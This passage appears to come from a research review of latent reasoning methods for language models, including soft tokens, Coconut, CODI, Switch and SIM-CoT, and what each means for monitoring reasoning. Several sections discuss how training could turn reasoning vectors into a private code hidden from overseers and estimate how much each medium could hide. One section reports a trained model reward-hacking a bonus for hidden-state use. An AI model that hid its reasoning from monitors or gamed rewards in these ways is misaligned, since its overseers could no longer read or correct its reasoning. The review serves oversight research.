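In other tests on GPT-2, accuracy fell to 24.5% without the matching term, because the model learned to write reasoning but didn't carry the skill over to the vectors. Removing the small network lowered accuracy by only about a point. Accuracy was 27.1% with a separate, already trained teacher, but recovered to 42.2% when the student also practiced writing reasoning. So the student's own practice at writing reasoning seems to matter more than sharing weights with the teacher.

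Shen and colleagues trained on about 385,000 problems in the style of GSM8K, once with solutions reduced to bare equations and once with solutions in sentences. These are their GSM8K results:

| Model and training text | Answer only | CODI | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, equations | 19.1% | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-2, sentences | 19.1% | 35.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, equations | 30.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
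| Llama-3.2-1B, sentences | 30.9% | 49.7% | 54.1% |

CODI matches written reasoning with GPT-2, as the paper claims, but not with Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model with about ten times as many parameters. The pattern was the same on three other arithmetic datasets, where CODI did slightly better than written reasoning with GPT-2 and worse with Llama. The written reasoning in these comparisons was also very short, averaging about 25 tokens for equations and 62 to 69 for sentences, so we can't tell from these results whether vectors could replace the thousands of tokens that a current reasoning model writes on a competition problem.

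The vectors contribute to CODI's accuracy. When *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* removed all of them at test time, the Llama model still scored about 30% on GSM8K. The paper treats this as evidence of a shortcut around step-by-step reasoning. But Shen and colleagues got about the same score by training the same model to answer directly, so the roughly 25 points CODI lost without the vectors plausibly depend on them.

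Six became the usual number of vectors. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at six for both CODI and Coconut. They suggest that fewer vectors can't hold all the steps of a typical problem, and that more vectors make training harder without adding anything useful. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also used six when it retrained both methods, training Coconut on models up to Qwen-4B.

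### How far the methods have scaled

By late 2026, researchers had tested Coconut and CODI on models of up to 8 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for Soft Thinking. Chang and colleagues give the broadest comparison at the larger sizes, again on GSM8K:

| Model | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.1% | 58.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.8% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 62.1% |

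Going from 3 to 8 billion parameters within the Llama family added less than 3 points for either method. Hao and colleagues had seen a similar problem in a small test, where Coconut improved on direct answers by 17.6 points with GPT-2 but by only 5.7 points with Llama-3.2-3B and 1.4 points with Llama-3-8B. They suggest that the switch to vectors is harder for larger models because they have had so much more training on language.

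In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Coconut's average benchmark score dropped from 50.3% on a smaller model to 41.5% at 8 billion parameters, below written reasoning. The paper attributes this to the separate input and output tables in larger models, which fits the geometric argument from Chang and colleagues. Their Llama results show no such drop, so the decline probably isn't inevitable, but neither paper found that Coconut gained much from the larger model.

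Chang and colleagues don't compare these scores with written reasoning. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) supplies a figure for one of the same models. Llama-3.2-3B scored 68.4% on GSM8K after training on written solutions in sentences, which is 9.5 points above the CODI score in the table. This comparison is rough because different teams trained the two models. Taken with the earlier results, though, it suggests that the gap between CODI and written reasoning grows with the model, from 0.4 points for GPT-2 to 6 for Llama-3.2-1B and perhaps 10 at 3 billion parameters. (The looped transformer in the paper's title almost closed the gap, at 68.1%, but it works by running layers repeatedly.)

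Scores also depend heavily on the base model. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026), Coconut and CODI both reached about 76% on GSM8K, well above anything in the table. On the harder MATH-500, they scored 46.6% and 48.3%. The paper's own method, Switch, reached 79.3% on MATH-500 with the same base model. But Switch also wrote about 1,700 tokens of visible text per problem, compared with about 10 for Coconut and CODI, so much of its advantage could come from that text.

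Coconut is also hard to train on more difficult mathematics, because its stages require solutions already divided into steps and the worked solutions in the MATH dataset are free-form prose. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) excluded Coconut from its MATH experiments for this reason. CODI can use such data because it matches activations only at the end of the solution. The paper's method beat CODI by about 2 points on models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and its output was about 87% shorter than with written reasoning.

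The number of vectors has grown even less than the size of the models. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained Coconut with different numbers of them:

| Vectors | Accuracy | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32.65% | 3.14× |
| 9 | 33.48% | 2.53× |
| 12 | 31.29% | 2.08× |
| 15 | 32.35% | 1.77× |
| 21 | 32.65% | 1.38× |

Increasing the number of vectors from 6 to 21 removed most of the speed advantage without changing accuracy. A model that reasons in writing, by contrast, can continue for thousands of tokens on a hard problem.

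Researchers have proposed at least two reasons for the limit. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes training that becomes unstable as the number of vectors increases, until the vectors become nearly identical and lose their distinct content. A later method, SIM-CoT, counters this by training each vector to reproduce a particular written step. Shen and colleagues point to the distance between the vectors and the training signal. CODI gets feedback only at the end of the sequence, so with six vectors the correction for the first must pass back through at least six steps, and a longer chain increases that distance.

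Even when training succeeds, the later vectors may add little. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) finds that once a model has settled on some candidate answers, further steps mostly revise those candidates, with diminishing gains. Running the full number of steps can also lose a better answer from earlier in the chain. The paper recommends stopping early, though it is hard to know when to stop without seeing what the remaining steps would add.

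Some recent work keeps part of the reasoning in text. The method in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) writes out the most important 20% of the tokens in each reasoning step and compresses the rest into a single vector. The paper still trains on the same augmented GSM8K data and uses Coconut and CODI as baselines.

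## Training choices that lead to each medium

Papers on soft tokens and hidden states mostly cover accuracy and computation, and seldom cover oversight. So a developer's choice of medium is likely to depend on which model they start from, how they want to train it and how much computation they have available. Each of these factors also affects how much of the model's reasoning a person can later read.

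### Adapting an existing model

Starting from a model that already reasons well in text takes the least compute. This choice favors soft tokens, because QwQ-32B could use them without any new training but solved nothing when it was given its own hidden states.

Even with training, the move to hidden states has to be gradual. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* describes this for Switch, a method that teaches Qwen3-8B to do parts of its reasoning in hidden states and the rest in text. When the researchers replaced all the text in those parts at once, the model learned to treat the hidden states as a blank stretch that did nothing. They had more success replacing a little more of the text in every part at each stage. Converting one whole part at a time worked less well, which they attribute to most of the response still being ordinary text that the model could predict without using the hidden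 states.

Using an existing model without retraining also helps make soft tokens readable. The model blends words according to the same probabilities it would use to write, so the weights in the blend at least begin with their usual meaning. Retraining a model on hidden states, as Coconut does, rewards any vector that makes the later text easier to predict, whether or not it resembles a word.

Soft tokens may not help much unless the model is trained to use them. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* found no benefit from using them in models trained on ordinary text, which agrees with the replication by Wu and colleagues. A developer who wants more from soft tokens has to train the model for it, which for reasoning models usually means reinforcement learning.

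### What reinforcement learning needs

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. GRPO is the most common version for reasoning models. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. GRPO subtracts the average reward (0.25) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.43), which gives the successes a score of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. It then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt's tokens in proportion to that score.

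This only works if the attempts differ and if each step has a probability that training can adjust. Ordinary sampling meets both conditions. With plain soft tokens, the same question always produces the same blend, so all eight attempts would contain identical reasoning, and no step would have a probability to adjust. The same is true of hidden states. Tang and colleagues call deterministic methods of both kinds "fundamentally misaligned with RL", and researchers have mostly responded by adding randomness to soft tokens.

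### Noise on the embedding

*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* adds random Gaussian noise to the finished blend s:

s̃ = s + σ·ε

Here ε is the noise and σ sets its size, about a third of the typical size of a token embedding. The model reads s̃ as its next input. The noise also supplies a log-probability for the step:

log π(s̃) = −‖s̃ − s‖² / (2σ²) + constant

In the four-word example, the blend was (0.4, 0.2). Suppose noise moves it to (0.7, 0). The squared distance is 0.13, so with σ = 0.33 the log-probability is −0.60 plus the constant. If the attempt succeeds, training moves the model's own blend at that point closer to (0.7, 0). If it fails, training moves the blend away from (0.7, 0).

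The researchers trained two Llama models and one Qwen model, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, allowing up to 512 reasoning tokens per attempt. They compared ordinary text, soft tokens, and fuzzy tokens (noisy embeddings of single words). This table shows Llama-3.2-3B's scores on MATH-500 when it reasoned in ordinary text at test time. Pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 sampled attempts is correct.

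| Training problems | Medium in training | One greedy attempt | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 38.0% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | Text | 34.6% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K | Fuzzy | 42.6% | 83.2% |
| GSM8K | Soft | 43.5% | 84.8% |
| MATH | Text | 49.1% | 78.7% |
| MATH | Fuzzy | 48.5% | 81.5% |
| MATH | Soft | 44.5% | 82.2% |
| DeepScaleR | Text | 49.6% | 78.1% |
| DeepScaleR | Fuzzy | 46.5% | 83.3% |
| DeepScaleR | Soft | 44.7% | 80.6% |

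The paper describes soft and text training as broadly comparable in accuracy on a single attempt, but soft training trailed by almost 5 points on two of the three problem sets. Soft training did better on 32 attempts (pass@32), mostly because text training made the model's attempts more alike, which lowered its score below the untrained model's. Soft training roughly preserved the untrained model's score.

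The largest gap also comes from a drop after text training. Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.4% on MATH-500 before any training. After training on GSM8K, it scored 44.7% with soft training and 20.2% with text training. The paper credits soft training with better generalization, but soft training barely changed the score, so the drop after text training is the result that needs explaining.

Models generally did best when they trained on soft or fuzzy tokens and then reasoned in ordinary text. This is the most useful result for oversight, because a developer could get the benefits of soft training and still deploy a model that writes a normal chain of thought. Soft training may also keep the model's language closer to what it learned from human writing. On ARC, a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average loss on the correct answer stayed at 2.82 after soft training but rose to 3.13 after text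 training. The experiments measured accuracy and loss, but didn't test whether a monitor can learn as much from the resulting text.

### Noise on the word probabilities

Zheng and colleagues object that adding noise to the finished vector gives training an ambiguous signal. Different blends of words can produce the same vector, so the vector alone doesn't show which words deserve credit for a correct answer. The noise can also push the vector outside the region that blends of words can produce, and then a list of weights no longer fully describes what the model received.

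Their method, SofT-GRPO, adds Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each word's probability before blending, as Wu and colleagues did without training. The software stores each noisy score g, which equals log p + ε. During training, each word contributes this to the step's log-probability:

−(g − log p) − e^−(g − log p)

The derivative with respect to log p is 1 − e^−ε, which increases with the noise ε. With the noise values from the earlier example (−0.2 for "add", 0.9 for "subtract" and 0.1 for "stop"), the derivatives are −0.22, 0.59 and 0.10. After a successful attempt, training therefore makes "subtract" much more likely, "stop" slightly more likely and "add" less likely.

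SofT-GRPO's blends are close to ordinary tokens. Zheng and colleagues keep only the top five candidates and use a softmax temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the earlier example. With the same noise, "subtract" then gets 98% of the weight instead of 68%. Training collapsed when they raised the temperature to 0.25 or loosened the limit on which words could enter the blend. They attribute both failures to vectors drifting away from the embeddings the model was trained on. If that's right, the need for stable training keeps the blends close to single words, which should make them easier to read. Still, some blends in the trained model gave high weight to both a word and its opposite, such as "Yeah" and "No".

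The team trained three models on DeepScaleR, about 40,000 mathematics problems, and compared SofT-GRPO with ordinary GRPO on text. These are averages over five benchmarks:

| Model | Text, one attempt | Soft, one attempt | Text, pass@32 | Soft, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.28% | 61.39% | 82.39% | 85.18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.60% | 32.83% | 55.32% | 57.06% |
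| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.69% | 73.74% | 88.12% | 90.18% |

The average gain is only 0.13 points with one attempt. It is 2.19 points with 32 attempts, but three of the five benchmarks are small competition sets, and one extra problem on AIME moves the score by 3.3 points. At 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning barely helped in either medium, since the model already scored 73.62% in text before training.

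SofT-GRPO also beat the published results for adding noise to the embedding, scoring 47.2% against 41.3% on MATH-500 with Llama-3.2-3B. The results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier experiments stopped reasoning at 512 tokens and SofT-GRPO allowed up to 32,768 at test time. Ordinary GRPO on text scored higher than both, at 48.3%.

### Averaging several draws

Multiplex Thinking needs no added noise because it draws several ordinary tokens at each step and averages their embeddings. The probability of the step is the product of the draws' probabilities. If three draws from the four-word example produce "add", "subtract" and "add", the probability is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108 and the average is (0.33, 0.33). GRPO can then raise or lower the probability of each drawn word as usual. When the model is nearly certain, the draws tend to be the same word, which makes the step an ordinary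 token.

Tang and colleagues trained two of the same DeepSeek models on DeepScaleR. Multiplex Thinking beat reinforcement learning on text in all 12 pairings of model and benchmark. It had the highest score of any method in 10 and tied for the highest in another. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 41.6% across the six benchmarks, compared with 37.7% for training on text. But soft tokens with Gumbel noise reached 40.3% without training, so most of that difference can't come from reinforcement learning.

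The limit on length probably matters more. Every response had to finish within 4,096 tokens, which favors Multiplex Thinking's shorter reasoning. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.7% on AIME 2024 under this limit, but 55.7% in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, where it could write eight times as much. Multiplex Thinking's advantage could shrink or vanish when the model has enough tokens to finish.

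*Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* adapts GRPO to blends in a similar way, adjusting the probability of one word in the blend or of all of them. This improved Qwen2.5-1.5B's results by 5 to 35% on seven of ten tasks from the Reasoning-Gym suite and matched text training's accuracy with half as many attempts per question.

The paper also acknowledges that a developer can easily reward the answer or the length of the reasoning but has trouble rewarding its content, because a judge needs coherent text. It suggests sampling one word from each blend and judging the resulting text. The difficulty of rewarding content can help a safety team. Korbak and colleagues value chains of thought partly because developers have mostly left their content out of the reward, and blends make it harder to start including it. But a developer whose model began to reason illegibly would also find it harder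 to train the model to stop.

### Applying reinforcement learning to hidden states

Switch gets around the lack of randomness in hidden states by keeping the random choices in the text. The model writes a marker to open a block of hidden states and another to close it. The preceding text and the model's weights determine every hidden state in the block, so these states need no probabilities of their own. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its text tokens, including the two markers. Training attempts run through the real hidden states, as they would in deployment.

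*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* presents this as a counterexample to claims that on-policy reinforcement learning can't optimize hidden-state feedback. It does show that a model with hidden-state steps can still learn from reinforcement learning. But the abstract goes too far in describing gradients passing through the recurrent computation, because the software saves memory by computing the hidden-state blocks without gradients during reinforcement learning. According to the paper's limitations section, the earlier staged training mainly determined what the hidden states contain. Reinforcement learning directly adjusted only when the model opened a block and what it wrote outside it.

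The size of the improvement is also unclear. The paper reports that accuracy on problems where the model used hidden states rose from 66.7% to 79.3%, but a more detailed table for the training run it analyzes shows a rise to only 67.8%. The 79.3% matches the overall score of a different, stronger run. Overall accuracy in the analyzed run rose from 70.0% to 78.0% during training, then fell to 72.6%.

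Part of Switch's reward was a bonus for using hidden states in a correct answer. Later in training, the model began using them on every problem, and the number of hidden-state blocks per problem rose from about 1 to about 13, with no gain in accuracy. The researchers stopped at an earlier checkpoint. They call the later behavior reward hacking, although the average reward was falling. Whatever caused it, safety teams have an obvious reason to look for rewards that favor unreadable steps. Switch does at least leave markers in the transcript that show an overseer where each block begins and ends.

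### What the Switch ablation shows

The researchers tested whether the hidden states mattered by interfering with them on problems the model had solved using at least one block. The test included only solved problems, so accuracy without interference was 100%.

| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each with zeros | 33.3% | 66.7 points |
| Skip the block | 81.0% | 19.0 points |
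| Replace each with a random vector of equal length | 90.5% | 9.5 points |

The last row is evidence against the paper's conclusion that the answer depends on the specific hidden state. The model still solved nine problems out of ten with random vectors, which contain none of the information it had computed. If the blocks contained essential reasoning, random vectors should have done about as much damage as zeros.

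Zeros could be harmful simply because the transformer's usual rescaling leaves a vector of zeros at zero, and the model never received such an input in training. A random vector of normal length still gives the layers a nonzero input, and attention can still bring in information about the problem from the earlier text. If so, Switch needs an input of roughly the right size, but the input's contents help only a little.

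The numbers are also small. The paper doesn't give the size of the subset, but the percentages fit 21 problems, which would make the losses 14, 4 and 2. Since the subset includes only problems the model got right, changing a few answers at random can only lower the score. On the full test set, accuracy was 72% with random vectors and 70% with the blocks skipped, close to the run's reported 72.6%.

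This is reassuring, because an overseer who reads only Switch's text probably misses little of its reasoning. It also makes Switch weak evidence about how reinforcement learning would affect a model that relied on its hidden states.

### Sending gradients through the vector

Readability may depend as much on whether gradients pass through the medium as on the medium itself. Suppose the next step in the four-word example would go better if the second number in its input were 0.1 lower. With hidden-state feedback, a gradient can push training toward that change, say from (3, −2) to (3, −2.1), whether or not the new vector means anything in words. With a soft token, training has to change the weights on the words. Moving 5% of the weight from "add" to "stop" turns (0.4, 0.2) into (0.4, 0.1). With a hard token, the random draw blocks the gradient, and training can only change how often the model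 draws each word.

Repeated over many steps, these small adjustments could turn a vector into a private code. Sheffield and colleagues had this kind of training in mind when they warned about feeding representations back into the model. Soft tokens are vulnerable too, since a model could learn that 61% "add" means one thing and 63% another. The methods differ in whether their training allows this:

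| Method | What the model reads back | Can gradients from later steps reshape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Thinking | Soft token | No, because it involves no training |
| *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* | Soft token with noise | No, training treats each noisy vector as fixed |
| SofT-GRPO | Soft token with noise | Apparently not, the software rebuilds it from stored weights |
| Multiplex Thinking | Average of drawn tokens | Not with equal weights |
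| Coconut and CODI | Hidden state | Yes |
| Switch | Hidden state | During staged training, but not reinforcement learning |

By default, Multiplex Thinking weights the words it draws by the model's own probabilities. A gradient could pass through those weights unless the software treats them as fixed. The same is true of weighted blends in *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*.

In practice, the main soft-token methods mostly avoid training that sends gradients back through the whole chain, while the hidden-state methods depend on it. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* points out that a developer could train plain soft tokens this way too, but avoids doing so because of the technical and memory problems. The paper says the same computational burden limited Coconut to six steps. This burden therefore provides some accidental protection, which better hardware or a more efficient algorithm could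 remove.

Blocking gradients doesn't rule out a private code. Reinforcement learning can still find blends of tokens that lead to rewards by trial and error, as it can with ordinary words, but with much less guidance about which small changes to make.

### Supervising each step

Gradients can also make hidden states more readable if the training target is readable text. Coconut and CODI never specify what each vector should contain. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, add a second language model during training, called the decoder, which has to write out one reasoning step from one hidden state. In the grass problem, it would receive the first vector and nothing else, and would have to produce "4−2=2". The training loss is:

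L = λ₁·L(step) + λ₂·L(answer)

L(step) is the decoder's next-token loss on the written steps, and its gradients pass through the decoder into the hidden states. L(answer) is the main model's loss on the answer, and the two λ values set the balance between these losses. The developer can discard the decoder after training, so running the model takes no extra compute.

Wei and colleagues designed this to stop Coconut's training from collapsing. In their experiments, accuracy rose as they increased the number of latent steps from one to four, then fell to 12.5% at five. When they passed the failed model's vectors through its output layer, they found mostly numbers and almost no operators such as plus or minus. A model can't do much arithmetic without knowing whether to add or subtract. With step supervision, training stayed stable up to the eight steps they tried, and accuracy on GSM8K improved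 for every model:

| Model and base method | Without SIM-CoT | With SIM-CoT | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

At 8 billion parameters, SIM-CoT still scores 7.6 points below written reasoning, although the abstract describes it as closing the gap on larger models. It averaged 65.2% on three other arithmetic datasets, compared with 62.6% for written reasoning, but CODI alone already scored 64.4%.

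As a side effect of this training, a developer who keeps the decoder can use it to translate the hidden states into readable text, and some monitors do this. But the loss only requires a vector to contain the written step. The vector may also contain other things, and the model may not use the step when it answers.

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* tests that last point. It counts Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised, and SIM-CoT and another method, CoLaR, as strongly supervised. CoLaR trains each vector to match the average of several consecutive tokens' representations. After the latent steps, the researchers added noise many times larger than the vectors themselves and let the model answer. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

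| Method | Supervision | GSM8K, normal → noise | ProsQA, normal → noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | 37.0% → 20.6% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| CODI | Weak | 55.6% → 27.5% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 56.0% → 10.1% | 100.0% → 97.6% |
| CoLaR | Strong | 25.2% → 3.3% | 98.2% → 60.9% |
| Written reasoning | Every token | 61.7% → 0.03% | 90.6% → 0.4% |

On arithmetic, the strongly supervised models lost most of their accuracy, while the weakly supervised ones kept about half. The paper concludes that stronger supervision makes a model less likely to find a shortcut around its latent steps. But SIM-CoT kept 97.6% on the ProsQA logic puzzles, so supervising every step didn't make those steps necessary there. The arithmetic pattern also doesn't hold for GPT-2, where the weakly supervised Coconut fell to 3.8% and SIM-CoT to 7.1%.

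The row for written reasoning is hard to interpret. ProsQA questions offer two choices, so a model that ignored its reasoning and guessed would score about 50%. The score of 0.4% suggests that the noise stopped the model from writing a sensible answer, so this is a poor test of how much the model relied on its reasoning.

The paper also describes a drawback of strong supervision, which is that the vectors keep fewer possible answers open. When GPT-2 answered each GSM8K question 100 times, it gave an average of 15.8 different answers with an improved version of Coconut and 3.2 with CoLaR. With Llama, though, CoLaR averaged 7.6 different answers, more than CODI's 6.4. The extra variety with GPT-2 was also of limited use. At least one of the improved Coconut's 100 answers was right for 69% of questions, but its most common answer was right for only 39%.

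The original Coconut tends to forget how to finish a solution in writing, so stopping its latent phase early often produces a bare answer. For the improved version, the researchers kept including examples from earlier training stages, which had fewer vectors and more text. The model then wrote out the remaining steps when stopped early, and GPT-2's accuracy with a full set of vectors rose from 34.1% to 41.1%. An overseer could therefore cut the latent phase short and read the rest of the solution as text. This text shows where the vectors already produced were leading, though it doesn't translate them.

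### How cost affects the choice

Generating fewer tokens is the clearest commercial reason to stop reasoning in text, and the savings are much larger with hidden states than with soft tokens. A model still generates soft tokens one at a time, so it saves only if it reaches an answer in fewer steps. Soft Thinking shortened reasoning by about 12 to 22%. Zheng and colleagues found that models trained with SofT-GRPO generated fewer tokens than an untrained model but not consistently fewer than models trained with GRPO on text, so a developer choosing on cost alone has little reason to pick SofT-GRPO.

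Hidden states save much more computation but lose much more accuracy. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Qwen3-8B trained on written reasoning scored 80.6% on MATH-500 and wrote about 2,080 tokens per problem. Coconut wrote about 10 visible tokens and scored 34 points lower. On the easier GSM8K problems, the loss was 12.5 points. The token counts overstate the saving because they leave out the passes that produce the vectors, but six or even sixteen extra passes are few compared with 2,000. A company answering many simple questions might accept the lower accuracy, while one selling a tool for difficult mathematics probably wouldn't.

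Switch recovers the accuracy but loses most of the token saving. On MATH-500, its accuracy was within about a point of that of written reasoning, but it used only 17% fewer visible tokens. Adding a bonus for brief correct answers shortened the text further, from 1,919 to 1,276 tokens in the analyzed run, but lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 69.0%.

Even where hidden states come closer to text in accuracy, the token savings so far come from short solutions. With SIM-CoT, Wei and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B's output on GSM8K from about 27 tokens to 7. A method that shortened a solution of several thousand tokens by a similar proportion, without losing accuracy, would give developers a strong financial reason to replace readable reasoning with hidden states. None of the methods here has done that, and for now text is more accurate on hard problems.

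## What a record of soft tokens shows

Software that runs a model on soft tokens has to compute a set of word weights at every step, so saving them costs almost nothing. An overseer who reads the saved weights sees a ranked list of candidates where a transcript would have one word. Wu and colleagues give an example from a problem about the 900 residents of a town called Aimeville. After "Okay," the largest weights were:

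| Step | Words and weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | so 0.56, let 0.44 |
| 2 | I 0.901, there 0.058 |
| 3 | need 0.518, have 0.458, 've 0.023 |

The top words read "so I need", like the start of an ordinary chain of thought. The list also shows that the model came close to starting with "let". A transcript would show that word only if sampling had picked it. An overseer would care more about a step that gave "fix" a weight of 0.55 and "delete" a weight of 0.40.

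A word in the list may have no effect on what follows, though. "Me" is the obvious word after "let", but it got a weight of less than one in a million at step 2. A log of soft tokens is easy to read, but an overseer also needs to know which entries the model used.

### Logging the right numbers

The log has to contain the weights as well as the blended vector, because different blends can produce the same vector. In the four-word square, an overseer who saved only (0, 0) couldn't tell whether the model was undecided between "add" and "subtract" or between "stop" and "repeat".

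The ambiguity that Zheng and colleagues pointed out applies to blends of the whole vocabulary, and truncation makes it milder. Two different blends of 15 words can produce the same vector only if the 30 or fewer embeddings involved are linearly dependent. That is unlikely by chance in a model like QwQ-32B, where each embedding has 5,120 numbers. An investigator with only the vectors could therefore probably work out the weights, but would have to search the vocabulary for the right words, a step that saving the weights avoids. Rounding would also make near-synonyms hard to separate.

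The log also has to record the weights used in the blend, because temperature, truncation and noise all change the probabilities after the model predicts them. In the earlier example with Gumbel noise, "add" had a probability of 0.60 and "subtract" 0.30, but the blend contained 0.30 of "add" and 0.68 of "subtract". A log of the original probabilities would wrongly show "add" as the larger part of the blend.

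If the software adds noise to the finished vector, as in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, the weights no longer fully describe the input, so the log must also include the noise. That method also needs a much longer list because it blends the full distribution, according to *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*, whose own method keeps a subset.

### How much one step can hold

One way to compare the mediums is to count how many different messages one step could store. The step's capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that number.

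| Medium | Assumptions | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Hard token | One of 128,000 words | 17 bits |
| Soft token | Ten of 128,000 words, with 8-bit weights | About 220 bits |
| Hidden state | 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each | 65,536 bits |

Choosing the ten words in a soft token takes 148 bits if their order doesn't matter. Nine of the weights take another 72 bits, and the tenth needs none because the weights add up to one. The total of 220 bits is about 13 times the capacity of a hard token, while the hidden state has about 300 times the capacity of the soft token. The latent reasoning survey by Zhu and colleagues makes a similar comparison without soft tokens, giving 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, a ratio of about 2,700.

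The difference also makes soft-token logs smaller. With these assumptions, 10,000 steps would take less than 300 kilobytes, compared with about 82 megabytes for hidden states.

These figures are upper limits on storage and don't measure how much a model uses. Ordinary tokens rarely carry close to 17 bits of new information, because the earlier text makes most of them predictable. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured the average entropy of QwQ-32B's blending weights, and at that average, a word drawn with those weights would add only about 0.26 bits to what the model could already predict.

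The limits on how much each medium can hold matter more in the worst case, where training somehow teaches a model to hide information there. At each step, a soft token that blends ten words could hide about a dozen words' worth of information, while a hidden state could hide nearly 4,000 words' worth.

### When a list of weights is nearly a hidden state

The 220-bit figure depends on keeping only ten words and rounding their weights. Without those restrictions, a list of weights can contain almost everything in the hidden state that produced it.

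The output layer computes p = softmax(Uh), where U has one row of numbers, u, for each token. For any two tokens i and j, taking logarithms and subtracting gives:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (uᵢ − uⱼ)·h

Softmax's shared divisor cancels out, which leaves a linear equation in the hidden state h. QwQ-32B has 151,643 tokens in its vocabulary and 5,120 numbers in its hidden state, so there are far more equations than unknowns. Unless the rows of U happen to leave some direction uncovered, exact probabilities determine h completely. (Many models rescale the hidden state just before the output layer, in which case its original length is lost.)

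In the square example, the hidden state (3, −2) gave scores of 5 for "stop", 1 for "add" and −1 for "subtract". An investigator who has only the probabilities can still recover the differences between these scores. The scores for "stop" and "add" differ by 4, and their vectors, (1, −1) and (1, 1), differ by (0, −2). So −2 times the hidden state's second number is 4, which makes that number −2. The scores for "add" and "subtract" differ by 2, which then gives 3 for the first number.

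Rounding makes the result less accurate. With 8-bit weights, the three probabilities become 250, 5 and 1 parts out of 255, and the same calculation gives (2.76, −1.96). Truncation loses more information. If the log keeps only "stop" and "add", the investigator can still find the second number, but learns only that the first is at least 2. For a 15-word blend in QwQ-32B, the investigator would have 14 equations for 5,120 unknowns.

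A complete, exact record of soft tokens looks like a list of words but is about as hard to interpret as a hidden state. Much of the information would be in the relative sizes of more than 100,000 tiny probabilities that a reader would dismiss as noise.

The model would receive less than this, because it reads the blended vector and not the list. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran their models in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a word with a weight of one in a million would usually leave the blend unchanged. Still, a developer who wants a readable record should truncate the blend before the model reads it, because truncating only the log would leave some of the model's input unrecorded.

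### A theory in which the top word isn't enough

A complete log is still more work to read than a transcript, and a monitor that expects text would need a single word per step. Keeping only the top word is reasonable if the others have little influence on the model. The main theoretical argument that they could matter comes from Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*. (This is a different Zhu from the survey's lead author.)

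In the graph reachability task, the model receives a list of one-way links, a starting point and two possible destinations, and must decide which destination the starting point leads to. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, and the question is whether A leads to D or F. A written chain of thought has to name one place at a time, so it might explore C and E before trying B.

In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, each vector instead contains every place reached so far, in equal amounts. This is what they mean by superposition:

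| Step | Places in the vector |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E |

The transformer needs only two layers for this. The first layer copies the start and end of each link to one position in the text. Attention in the second layer selects the links that start from a place already in the vector and adds their endpoints to it. A small network then removes faint traces of other places and gives the remaining ones equal weight. At the end, the model compares the two destinations with the vector and outputs D, because the vector contains D but not F.

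The number of steps needed is at most the graph's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between its points. In the best known result for written reasoning by a model with a fixed number of layers, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of points. But nobody has proved that text needs that many steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave the question to future work.

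If soft tokens worked this way, the top word at step 2 would be one of five tied candidates, and a log that recorded only that word would miss the other four. A complete log would list exactly which places the model had reached, so superposition doesn't by itself make reasoning unreadable.

However, the construction feeds back hidden states, not soft tokens. Its hidden states are easy to read because Zhu and colleagues assume that all embeddings are perpendicular to each other, so the amount of each word can be measured separately. This requires each embedding to have at least as many numbers as there are words, and embeddings in real language models have far fewer.

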